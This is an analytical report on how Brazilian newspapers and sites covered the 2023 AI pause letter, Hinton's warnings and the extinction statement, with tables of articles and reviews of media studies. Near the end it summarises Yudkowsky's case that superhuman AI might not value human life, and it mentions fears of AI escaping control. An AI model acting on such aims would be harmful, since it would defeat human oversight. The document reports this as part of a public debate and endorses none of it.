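# How the Latin American press covered the 2023 AI pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement

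## The three warnings and the ways newspapers could read them

Three public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence reached newspapers around the world within about nine weeks in 2023. In late March, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make those systems possible, left Google and began to talk about their dangers. On 30 May, the heads of three leading AI companies and several hundred other people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Latin American newspapers and news sites reported all three warnings, sometimes in articles by their own journalists and sometimes by publishing foreign news agency reports.

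Editors could present the danger as real, as sales talk by the companies, as a diversion from harms that AI was already causing, or simply as something that famous people had said. There appears to be no published study of how often Latin American editors chose each of these, so the evidence on coverage has to come from individual articles and from broader studies of how the press writes about AI. The warnings themselves are better documented, because their texts and the arguments over them in the English-language press survive.

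### What the warnings said

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, but newspapers reported it from 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the newest model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said the pause should be public and verifiable. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause quickly.

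The signers gave their reasons as a series of questions, starting with machines flooding the public with propaganda and the automation of jobs, and ending with "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the loss of control of civilization. A journalist in a hurry could accurately report only the propaganda or only the nonhuman minds. The letter also made less dramatic requests, including regulators for AI, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm.

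More than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter when the first reports appeared, and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the list, but news coverage led with Elon Musk. Time's first-day report, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), noted that the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had appeared among the signatories and then vanished. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that somebody had maliciously added false names. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, though the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the agency that Musk had no role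 in drafting the letter.

Hinton's warnings began with an interview in the New York Times on 1 May. Hinton was 75, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and had not signed the pause letter. He told the reporter Cade Metz that his immediate worry was a flood of false photos, videos and text, after which the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". His next worry was jobs, and further off he feared autonomous weapons and systems that write and run their own computer code. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

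Hinton objected the same day to one part of the story. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced his tweet denying that he had left in order to criticize Google and saying that the company had "acted very responsibly". A day later he told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle", as Korn reported. Newspapers could therefore present him as a whistleblower, but his tweet gave them little basis for saying he was blowing the whistle on Google.

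The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, issued the extinction statement on 30 May. The 22-word text begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in the New York Times. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the text was kept short to unite people who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies. But DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the signers had not said what the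 risks were or who should deal with them.

Newspapers could therefore read each warning differently. The pause letter called for a specific act, so people could argue about whether it was possible, and Musk's signature raised the suspicion that a rival was trying to slow OpenAI down. Hinton had no organization behind him and no product to sell, and a scientist with regrets made a good story. The extinction statement proposed no measure that could fail, but its signatories included people who were building and selling the technology, which gave skeptical reporters an obvious reason to question it.

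Press reports also mixed up the warnings. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), which credits the agencies AFP and Reuters, says Hinton told the New York Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That phrase comes from the pause letter, and Metz had quoted it when describing the letter. The error is small, but any outlet reprinting such a text would have repeated it.

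### Five readings, and how to assign them

Researchers who study news use the word "frame" for the angle from which a story presents its subject. A frame shows in the headline, the choice of sources and words, and what the journalist leaves out. Perrigo's report for Time had Musk in the headline and gave two signers room to explain themselves, but included no critic. Two days later, a Reuters story about the same letter focused on four researchers who objected to it. Both reports were accurate, but their readers would have formed rather different ideas of the letter.

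A content analysis selects a set of articles by a stated rule and sorts them into categories, by hand or by computer. The rule keeps the researcher from picking only the articles that suit the argument. Individual articles collected without such a rule can prove that some newspaper took a given line, but not that the line was common.

Five readings cover most of what a newspaper could do with the three warnings:

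- The alarm reading: the article presents the danger as real and serious.
- The hype reading: the article, or a source it quotes, holds that the warning serves the commercial interests of those who issued it, or exaggerates what their products can do.
- The distraction reading: the article, or a source it quotes, holds that the warning draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
- The futility reading: the article accepts the danger or sets it aside, and argues that a pause would not happen or would not work.
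- Plain relay: the article reports who said what and offers no assessment of its own. Agency stories, the texts that Reuters, AFP or AP write and many outlets publish under new headlines, are often of this kind.

The reading assigned to an article depends on who expresses it. An article counts as alarmed only if the journalist expresses the alarm, in the narration or in a headline that states the danger as fact. Quoting Hinton is not enough, because any report of his warnings does that. A hype, distraction or futility reading may come from the journalist or from somebody quoted, but the two cases need separate labels, because one skeptical sentence from a professor in the ninth paragraph is weak evidence of the newspaper's view. Only unsigned editorials give the newspaper's own view, since signed columns give their writers' views.

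One article can fit several readings. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) simply relays the warning in its own narration. The hype reading appears through a source, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected a link between the publicity about AI's dangers and the executives' calls for regulation. Other articles are harder to classify. Perrigo wrote that "many experts" feared humanity was "sleepwalking into catastrophe", without naming them or giving an opposing view. That leans towards the alarm reading, though another reader might fairly call it relay.

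### The hype argument

Two days after the first reports of the pause letter, the columnist Brian Merchant made the commercial argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that an executive would keep telling the public how frightening his own product was because fear makes ordinary users want to try it and, more importantly, leads companies to buy it. Merchant drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared that competitors would do it first. Merchant also argued that a firm that truly thought its product dangerous would not attach it to a search engine.

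This argument works well against OpenAI but rather poorly against the pause letter, since Perrigo had found no OpenAI employees among the signers. It fits the extinction statement much better, and the Los Angeles Times quoted Merchant's column again on 30 May.

Critics of the letter had another version that does not depend on anyone's motives. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises its target. The letter cited OpenAI's own paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive", which, in the critics' view, helped make the company's tools seem otherworldly. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of language models the letter cites,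 agreed with some of its proposals but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype".

By the end of May, critics were also worried about regulation. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders behind the extinction statement were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules they proposed would entrench them further.

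The signers' main reply was that most of them had nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. The pause letter is a more mixed case, because many professors signed it but so did Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and other heads of AI firms. The Obsolete Newsletter, which reviewed the public statements of technology executives in late 2024, added that if talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia should have joined in, but they mostly played the danger down. Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and became more optimistic as the company neared profitability. One commenter answered that this record also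 fits a man who used fear to raise money and stopped when it no longer brought money in.

The hype argument therefore looks weak as an explanation of why several hundred people signed. It is harder to dismiss the claim that the warnings helped the companies' reputation, which could be true even if the signers acted in good faith.

### The distraction argument

Critics who made the distraction argument usually started by listing harms that were already happening. AI Snake Oil paired each of the letter's fears with a present harm. It paired floods of deliberate propaganda with careless reliance on chatbots, citing the news site CNET, which had published 77 machine-drafted financial articles and later found errors in 41. It paired the end of all jobs with the treatment of artists whose work companies had used without payment and of workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT at under two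 dollars an hour. It paired the fear of AI escaping human control with chatbots that leak confidential data.

Hinton's warnings drew the same complaint. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to his remarks by warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Others objected to who was getting the attention. In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, signers of another open letter pointed to media profiles of Hinton and complained that warnings had long gone unheard unless they came from a "masculine tech executive". They counted Hinton's remarks as the latest example. Latin American editors might have had their own reasons to take up that objection, because Californian companies and North American professors were conducting the debate largely among themselves.

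Lazar and colleagues made the most careful case for putting present harms first. They allowed that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signers thought current systems could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. Since they were not doing that, they presumably believed the danger was some way off.

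The signers answered that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Tegmark told Reuters that both deserved to be taken seriously. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed discrimination, disinformation and damage to labor markets among the reasons for a pause. Brauner and Chan argued that the two kinds of harm have common causes. Engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release the systems anyway. Audits and public oversight would therefore help with both. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and added that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Price had signed the pause letter.

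This shows that a person can care about both extreme risks and present harms, but not that newspapers and ministers do, and a front page has limited space. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to remain in the conversation without dominating it, so the two sides were closer than their headlines suggested and disagreed mostly about how much attention each concern deserved. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

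Newspapers could also dismiss the pause as futile, as Hinton did even though he thought AI posed an existential risk. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), and told CNN that if the United States stopped, China would not. AI Snake Oil doubted that anybody could contain the technology, because language models were cheap to build compared with nuclear weapons and small ones already ran on a laptop. The Future of Life Institute replied that it wanted to stop only the very largest training runs, which few companies could afford, and that six months was too short for others to catch up.

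### What became of the warnings

The pause never happened, as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted when the extinction statement appeared, and the labs went on to train far more powerful systems. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had signed the pause letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio among others, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In August 2026 the newsletter in which Akhil had promoted the pause letter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies were asking for an option to slow down.

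## Folha de S.Paulo and O Globo

Folha de S.Paulo, based in São Paulo, and O Globo, based in Rio de Janeiro, lead Brazil's newspapers in print and online circulation. The second half of *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG)* (Ribeiro, 2024), an undergraduate journalism dissertation at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, is a useful record of how they reported the three warnings. It lists 76 articles from Folha's website and 72 from O Globo's, with the date, headline, section and origin of each, and reproduces most of them in full.

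The dissertation analyzes the content of AI coverage in general and does not count how often the papers interpreted the warnings in each way. Its annexes also serve as an archive where anyone can find and read the articles about the warnings.

### Ribeiro's collection

Ribeiro studied how the two papers presented generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She searched both websites and got 113 results from Folha and 604 from O Globo. To keep only news reporting on the subject, she removed duplicates, articles that mentioned it only in passing, opinion articles, blogs and newsletters. The remaining Folha articles run from 19 December 2022 to 29 June 2023 and the O Globo articles from 29 December 2022 to 30 June 2023, so all three warnings fall inside the period. But she kept about two-thirds of Folha's results and only about one in eight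 of O Globo's, so if an article is missing from the O Globo list, that is weak evidence that the paper never published it.

Ribeiro's main finding was that the two papers ran most of the articles in different sections. Folha put 69.7% of them in its technology section and 27.6% under Economy, while O Globo put 90.3% under Economy. She concluded that Folha tried to combine impartiality with thoughtful criticism, and that O Globo prioritized markets, competition between companies and uncertainty about the future of various professions.

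The headlines support this conclusion better than the section labels do, since a large part of the O Globo list is about investments, product launches and Nvidia's share price. The labels are weaker evidence than they look because O Globo also filed stories under Economy that aren't really business news, including its article on Hinton's departure from Google, a story about a ChatGPT bug and an interview with a researcher who wanted the precautionary principle applied to AI.

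For the close reading, Ribeiro ran Folha's 53 technology articles and O Globo's 65 economy articles through Voyant, a program that counts words, and then analyzed five articles for each of the most common terms. For Folha, these were ChatGPT, technology, Google, companies and Microsoft. Selecting articles this way mostly turns up company news. But across all 53 Folha articles, "Google" appears 158 times, "OpenAI" 115 times and "Nvidia" 56 times, and no word for risk, danger or safety is among the twenty most common.

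Ribeiro called the pause letter emblematic of a time when AI coverage stopped being purely technical and took up ethics and regulation. She thought the letter might have influenced what Brazilian papers published, but she did not test this.

### Three articles out of 148

Only three of the 148 articles are about one of the three warnings. Folha ran one on the pause letter and one on Hinton, and O Globo ran one on Hinton. Neither paper's list has a headline about the extinction statement. All three articles came from foreign news organizations and simply relay the warnings. This count covers only Ribeiro's collection, and the papers certainly published more about AI than she kept.

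At least four other Folha technology articles mention the pause letter or Hinton in coverage of other subjects. The table lists all seven, with headlines in English, some shortened.

| Date (2023) | Paper and headline | Origin | Main voices | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Folha: "The alert from a thousand experts about 'risk to humanity'" | BBC News Brasil | The pause letter, Goldman Sachs | Plain relay |
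| 2 May | Folha: "AI pioneer leaves Google to warn about danger of the technology" | New York Times | Hinton, Jeff Dean of Google | Plain relay, with a futility argument from Hinton |
| 2 May | O Globo: "'The Godfather of AI' leaves Google" | New York Times | Hinton | Plain relay |
| 11 April | Folha: "Brazilian tried to create a chatbot at age 9" | Folha staff | The founders of Character.AI | Relay in passing; the founders want development to continue |
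| 16 May | Folha: "For OpenAI founder, regulation is essential" | Financial Times | Sam Altman, US senators | Relay in passing |
| 18 May | Folha: "AI pioneer says governments must act fast" | Financial Times | Yoshua Bengio | Relay, with a doubt from Bengio that the letter would work |
| 29 May | Folha: "The 3 stages of AI and why the 3rd could be fatal" | BBC News Brasil | A Future of Life Institute researcher, Hinton, others | Alarm |

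The oddest thing about the collection is that it leaves out the extinction statement. Folha's list has nothing between 29 May and 6 June. O Globo's entry for 30 May is a New York Times article about companies that make money by detecting AI fakes, and its entry for 31 May is about a voluntary code of conduct that the United States and the European Union were drafting.

At least one of the two papers probably reported the extinction statement, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. Ribeiro probably missed the coverage because she was looking for articles on generative AI, and a journalist can report a warning about extinction without using that term.

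On 28 April, a month before the Center for AI Safety issued the extinction statement, Folha published a Financial Times article about the merger of Google's two AI laboratories. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the center said that how much influence DeepMind kept would greatly affect how responsible Google was.

### The pause letter in Folha

Folha's article on the pause letter appeared on 30 March, a day after the first reports elsewhere. It came from BBC News Brasil, the BBC's Portuguese-language service. The headline puts "risk to humanity" in quotation marks and attributes the alert to the signers, described as "a thousand experts". The subheading adds that the group wants a six-month pause in training systems more elaborate than GPT-4.

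The opening paragraph describes the group more accurately, as AI specialists and technology executives. The article then quotes a long passage from the letter about laboratories in an out-of-control race to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. It names Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and mentions some DeepMind researchers without naming them. It omits Bengio and Stuart Russell, who could best have justified the word "experts".

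The middle of the article gives the letter's demands, including a government moratorium, and explains what GPT-4 is. It then introduces the Future of Life Institute as a nonprofit with Musk among its outside advisers. This detail is the closest the article gets to the hype reading, and a suspicious reader could start from it, but the article does not mention that Musk's foundation gave the institute money or that anybody thought the letter served the signers' interests.

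The writer names disinformation and the loss of jobs to automation as dangers that the institute saw in powerful AI. The writer does not mention the letter's more dramatic questions, about nonhuman minds and the loss of control.

The article, which opens with a threat to humanity, ends with a section headed with the 300 million jobs that could disappear. The last source quoted is a report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which estimated that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs and take over a quarter of work tasks in the United States and Europe. The bank also thought that AI might create new jobs and raise productivity.

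The article contains no interviews and only relays its two sources, the letter and the bank's report. Every quotation comes from the letter. The four researchers whose objections Reuters reported the next day are naturally absent, but the article also includes no other critics and nobody from Brazil. A reader in São Paulo could reasonably have concluded that the "risk to humanity" consisted mainly of fake news and unemployment.

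### Two headlines for one Hinton interview

On 2 May both papers published Cade Metz's New York Times interview with Hinton in Portuguese. O Globo stayed close to the American headline but called Hinton "o poderoso chefão da IA", after the Brazilian title of the film *The Godfather*. The nickname sounds more like a crime boss in Portuguese than in English. Folha used "padrinho", the ordinary word for a godfather, in the text but not in the headline.

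Folha's subheading says Hinton has joined "the chorus of critics" of the companies' aggressive race for generative AI. The wording comes from the article, but it is close to the impression Hinton objected to on the day the interview appeared, when he denied leaving Google in order to criticize it. The full text is fairer to the company. In it, Hinton says Google had been a proper steward of the technology until the previous year, but was now racing to release the same kind of product because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The article also includes a short reply from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, about the company's commitment to a responsible approach.

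Folha's translator also softened Metz's description of Hinton's path from groundbreaker to "doomsayer", translating the last word as "arauto da derrota" (herald of defeat).

Only one sentence in the interview presents a dissenting view, that many other experts, including some of Hinton's students and colleagues, consider the threat hypothetical. Metz does not name them or give their reasons. The best argument against a pause comes from Hinton, who says that the competition between the technology giants may be impossible to stop. He says AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because nobody can tell whether a company or a country is working on it in secret. But he also says that scientists should not develop the technology further until they understand whether they can control it. This is close to what the pause letter asked for, although he had not signed it.

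### The warnings as background to other stories

The only article in the table by Folha's own staff is a profile of Daniel de Freitas, a Brazilian engineer who left Google and founded the chatbot company Character.AI with Noam Shazeer. The company had just reached a $1 billion valuation, and the profile is mostly an admiring story about a boy who tried to build a chatbot at nine. Near the end of the section on investment, the reporter notes that some people were asking whether the technology had become a risk to humanity, and cites the pause letter.

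De Freitas and Shazeer wanted development to continue. Shazeer compared current language models to aircraft that can carry only a pilot on a short flight, to illustrate how much further they could go. His name had appeared among the signatories and vanished within hours, and Character.AI told Folha that someone had forged it.

The two founders in this article, who had a billion-dollar company, did not want a pause and did not talk about catastrophe. That counts a little against the idea that fear was the industry's standard sales pitch, at least in April 2023. The reporter did not explore whether the warnings were hype, though the article had material for it.

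The Financial Times supplied two articles in May. One previewed Altman's first appearance before the US Congress and mentioned the pause letter and Hinton's resignation in successive paragraphs, as signs of growing alarm. The other, an interview with Bengio, is the most balanced treatment in the collection. Bengio had signed the pause letter without believing that it would work. He argued that because AI researchers disagree, nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous, and that this uncertainty is itself a reason for protective measures.

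The Bengio article separates near-term dangers, such as disinformation and discrimination against minorities, from the long-term threat of more autonomous systems. It mentions that the near-term harms are the focus of the institute founded by Timnit Gebru, one of the four researchers who had objected to the pause letter, though the translator mistook her for a man. The other six articles don't mention these critics, and this one omits their complaint that the warnings draw attention away from near-term harms.

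BBC News Brasil's article of 29 May is much more alarming. It describes three stages of AI: today's narrow systems, a general intelligence equal to a person's, and a superintelligence. The writer explains that the third is so advanced that it will change the world completely, "even at the cost of human existence". The preceding sentence attributes the forecast to experts, so a strict reader might call this relay too. But the article is an alarm reading because the headline presents it as an explanation of why the third stage could be fatal, and the writer structures the whole article around the experts' scheme.

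The article presents the pause letter as proof of how close the second stage is. It says more than 1,000 technology experts asked for a pause because people believed that human-level AI was about to arrive. The letter had given several reasons, some of them quite ordinary, as the same news service had reported in March. This time the service quoted the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, which it had left out before. In the text as Ribeiro reproduced it, a garbled sentence omits Musk's name and identifies him only as the owner of Tesla.

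The article quotes Carlos Ignacio Gutiérrez, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, several times and gives him the last word. It identifies his employer, which had published the letter. The opposing view comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected tiny robots to make people immortal by 2030. The section contrasting the two camps is headed "Extinction or immortality", which could leave readers thinking that these were the only two positions. The article mentions in one clause that there is much debate about whether a machine can acquire broad, human-like intelligence, but it quotes nobody who argues that one cannot. Somewhat at odds with the article's overall tone, Hinton says that AI will bring far more benefits than risks in the short term and that people should not stop developing it.

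Traces of the warnings also appear in other Folha stories. An AFP text on Altman's testimony, which Folha ran on 16 May, mentions in one sentence, without names, critics who fear prejudice and disinformation and others who fear the end of humanity. In mid-June, Folha's report on the European Parliament's AI law said that "European scientists" had asked for a moratorium on the most powerful systems. This may be a third- or fourth-hand reference to the pause letter, with its signers wrongly described as European.

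### What the papers' own journalists wrote

By Ribeiro's count, Folha produced 52.6% of its articles itself. O Globo produced 26.4% itself and another 15.3% with international agencies, while Bloomberg alone supplied 37.5%. The Folha figure is probably too high. Ribeiro credited the paper with a 2 May story about Samsung banning ChatGPT, but the story cites a Samsung representative who spoke to AFP and an internal document that AFP had obtained. O Globo's version carries AFP's name.

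Both papers bought a lot of material from foreign suppliers, so it is not very surprising that three articles on the warnings all came from abroad. Three articles are also too few to show that editors were especially inclined to leave this subject to those suppliers.

Folha's newsroom wrote one very alarming headline of its own. On 11 April the paper announced that experts saw the same catastrophic potential in AI as in a nuclear war. The source was Stanford University's annual report on AI, which cited a survey of researchers from May and June 2022 in which 36% thought that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. The subheading gives the correct proportion, about a third, but the headline omits it and attributes a minority view to experts in general. The article is unrelated to the three warnings, but it shows that a Brazilian newsroom compared AI to nuclear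 war seven weeks before the extinction statement did.

O Globo took a different approach, publishing three articles of its own on AI on 2 April, four days after the first reports of the pause letter. One described where companies were already finding business opportunities, and another was an interview with the president of IBM Brasil. The third predicted that AI would eliminate jobs and change professions but raise productivity. These headlines closely fit Ribeiro's description of the paper.

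An exception came three days later, when O Globo interviewed the coordinator of MediaLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. In the headline, she warned against repeating "what we did with social media". She complained that Silicon Valley had turned social life into a big laboratory, and she wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle to AI, as they do to environmental hazards. The headline and subheading do not mention the pause letter, but her position overlaps with it, because both would have developers hold back until they can show that a system is safe. She based her argument on the harm that social media had already done rather than on superintelligence.

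In May, both papers covered the dangers of AI through translated articles, while Brazilian journalists reported on efforts to regulate it in Brazil. On 4 May, two days after the Hinton interview, O Globo reported that Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, had introduced a bill to regulate AI. On 15 May, Folha ran a staff article on Brazil's chance to be among the first countries with such a law.

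Both papers published complaints about AI hype, but in this collection none were directed at the people who issued the warnings. In February, in the only interview in Folha's 76 articles, Pattie Maes of MIT compared AI that writes by itself to a parrot and warned that the public tends to believe what it produces. On 17 May O Globo ran a New York Times story about Microsoft researchers who saw signs of human reasoning in GPT-4, and noted in the subheading that critics found the claim exaggerated. In June a Folha article on AI in newsrooms cited a study from Columbia University's journalism school that faulted the press. The study compared the excitement over ChatGPT with earlier waves over cryptocurrencies and virtual reality, and recommended that editors run fewer "hyperbolic" headlines.

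### The opinion pages

Ribeiro left out editorials and opinion columns, the most likely place to find the warnings described as hype or a distraction. Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) included them in *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, which covers the print editions of the same two papers in January 2024, seven months after the extinction statement. They collected 134 items containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" and removed those that mentioned it only incidentally, leaving 52 from each paper. They recorded each item's topic, genre, and number and kind of sources, and judged whether it presented AI as good, bad or neither.

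Just over half of the items were neutral, about a quarter were positive and 22% were negative. The two papers differed a good deal:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Folha, news | 43% | 33% |
| Folha, opinion | none | 60% |
| O Globo, news | about 17% | 3% |
| O Globo, opinion | 9% | 9% |

These percentages imply that no more than about five of O Globo's 52 items were negative, while the two papers together had about 23, so Folha must have published at least 18 negative items. This agrees with Ribeiro's impression that Folha was the more critical paper, and the two are based on different years and methods. The figures are approximate, and the study is inconsistent about the share of opinion pieces, giving it as a little over a third of the sample in one place and about a fifth in another.

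Essenfelder and Ranieri judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion and little to stimulate debate. They based this mainly on the sources cited. Most items cited only one or two, and seven cited none. The most common source was a quotation taken from another news outlet, followed by people in business. Academics, politicians and civil society were cited far less often. Folha's article on the pause letter would fit this description because it relied on a published letter and a bank's report.

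They also called the picture readers got simplistic and uncritical. That is harder to accept for Folha, because its opinion pages ran no favorable items that month. A hostile article can still be shallow, but "uncritical" seems the wrong word for it.

The three warnings may not explain the gloom of Folha's opinion writers, since commentators in Portugal were already hostile to ChatGPT before the warnings appeared. Essenfelder (2024), in *Boas notícias, más opiniões*, examined 53 articles about ChatGPT published in the Portuguese newspapers Público and Expresso in January and February 2023. The news articles were mostly positive or neutral, and the emotion he found most often in them was surprise. In opinion pieces it was anger, and fear was also associated with them.

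Negative articles in the Brazilian study do not amount to alarm either. The tone depended heavily on the topic. Articles on the economy mostly linked AI with efficiency and opportunity, and only four were negative. Among articles on politics, 13 were negative and none positive, and they used the vocabulary of fake news, manipulation and lack of control. The more specific subjects that Essenfelder and Ranieri listed include elections, regulation, digital crime, the Davos forum and film dubbing, but not human extinction.

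## Other Brazilian newspapers, magazines and technology sites

Three articles in Ribeiro's collection cover the warnings, and none of them quotes anyone from Brazil. But within a day of the first reports of the pause letter, Romani (2023) asked Brazilian academics about it for O Estado de S. Paulo, the São Paulo daily known as Estadão. The main point of his article, published on 30 March, was that they expected the letter to do little to slow the technology down.

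The futility reading here comes from the people quoted. The Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, a Jesuit university institute, republished a shortened version the same day that quotes three academics, all doubtful. Romani adds a little irony by putting the word "notables" in quotation marks when describing the signers.

### Why the academics expected the letter to fail

Reinaldo Bianchi, a professor at the FEI university center, told Romani to look at the history of nuclear weapons and see whether anyone had paused their development. He said nobody would pause, because countries and companies develop powerful technology to profit and stay competitive, and because each fears that a competitor or an enemy will develop it first. That fear matters as much as the profit, since it could keep a company in the race even if its managers thought the race was dangerous.

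Romani noted that China had a national plan to become an AI power by 2030. Anderson Soares, who coordinated an AI center at the Federal University of Goiás, doubted that China would stop, and compared the request to asking Microsoft in the 1990s to give up developing Windows. Fernando Osório of the University of São Paulo was more concerned with enforcement. He compared the letter to efforts to ban nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and "killer robots", and pointed out that even on global warming, governments sign letters of intent with no guarantee of meeting the targets.

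Bianchi's prediction was right, since no lab paused, but the historical argument that a pause was impossible is weaker than it sounds. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The pause letter asked for six months, and these governments stopped for nearly three years despite distrusting each other far more than OpenAI and Google do. Bianchi could fairly reply that all three kept building bombs in the meantime, and that France, which had not joined them, tested its first one in 1960.

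Brazil's own history weakens the claim that every country with the means will go ahead. Brazil and Argentina both ran nuclear programs that could have led to weapons, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. Osório's example of chemical weapons also partly weakens the claim, since most countries have joined the treaty banning them and destroyed the stocks they declared, although Syria went on using them after it joined.

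The pause letter listed its own precedents in a footnote: human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. These aren't very good precedents for AI either. Bianchi's argument is largely about money, and hardly any company stood to make much from cloning people.

Governments have held back when they wanted to and could check on each other, but the examples are weak evidence about a technology that many companies expect to get rich from. A supporter would point to the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, which would bind every company and so remove the fear that competitors will carry on, at least within one country. A moratorium doesn't deal with Soares's point about China, for which the Future of Life Institute relied on its argument that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

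China's government was also stricter with its AI companies than the comparison with Windows suggests. Less than two weeks after Romani's article, AFP reported that China would require security assessments of products like ChatGPT. This is far less restrictive than halting research, and a government can require such assessments while still wanting to win the race.

Some signers had never expected a pause. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported Musk's admission in June. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, explained that he had signed to alert the public and wanted time for national and international rules. If the purpose was to start an argument about regulation, the letter could have succeeded even if the academics' prediction was correct. But people who ask for something they don't expect to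 get invite suspicion that they want something else, and Musk was already suspected of this.

### Crusoé and Tecmasters

*Inteligência artificial* (2023), published in the magazine Crusoé around the beginning of April, asks in its full headline whether AI is a threat to humanity but does not answer the question. Its only interviewee is André Miceli, who ran the Brazilian edition of MIT Technology Review. He thought it prudent to stop and take stock because nobody knew what would happen as these technologies interacted, and because AI that generates more AI develops exponentially.

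Later in the article, Miceli says that nobody will manage to regulate how people develop algorithms, and that governments should concentrate on AI's effects on society. This is hard to reconcile with his support for the letter, since a moratorium on training is a rule about development. He may have wanted the labs to pause voluntarily and governments to regulate AI's effects, in which case he was closer to Romani's academics than his first quotation suggests. The writer calls for immediate regulation and mentions Italy's decision to block ChatGPT over privacy, but expresses no fear for humanity. Apart from the headline, the article relays the news and quotes one sympathetic source.

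The Rio Times, an English-language news site in Brazil, was less restrained. Costa's headline, *Stop everything; artificial intelligence is out of control*, attributes those words to Musk in quotation marks. The Future of Life Institute used "out-of-control" to describe the race between the labs, and its letter did not ask anyone to stop everything.

On 1 April, Nakagawa (2023) reported for the technology site Tecmasters on a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Yudkowsky wanted to stop AI development altogether. He had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He still considered a six-month pause better than nothing.

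The letter focused on AI that could compete with people, but Yudkowsky worried about AI smarter than people, which he thought a lab might create without noticing. He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human life, and that engineers could not learn from failed attempts as they normally do, because the first failure would kill everyone. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He therefore considered a six-month pause too short, and said that nobody had a plan for using it.

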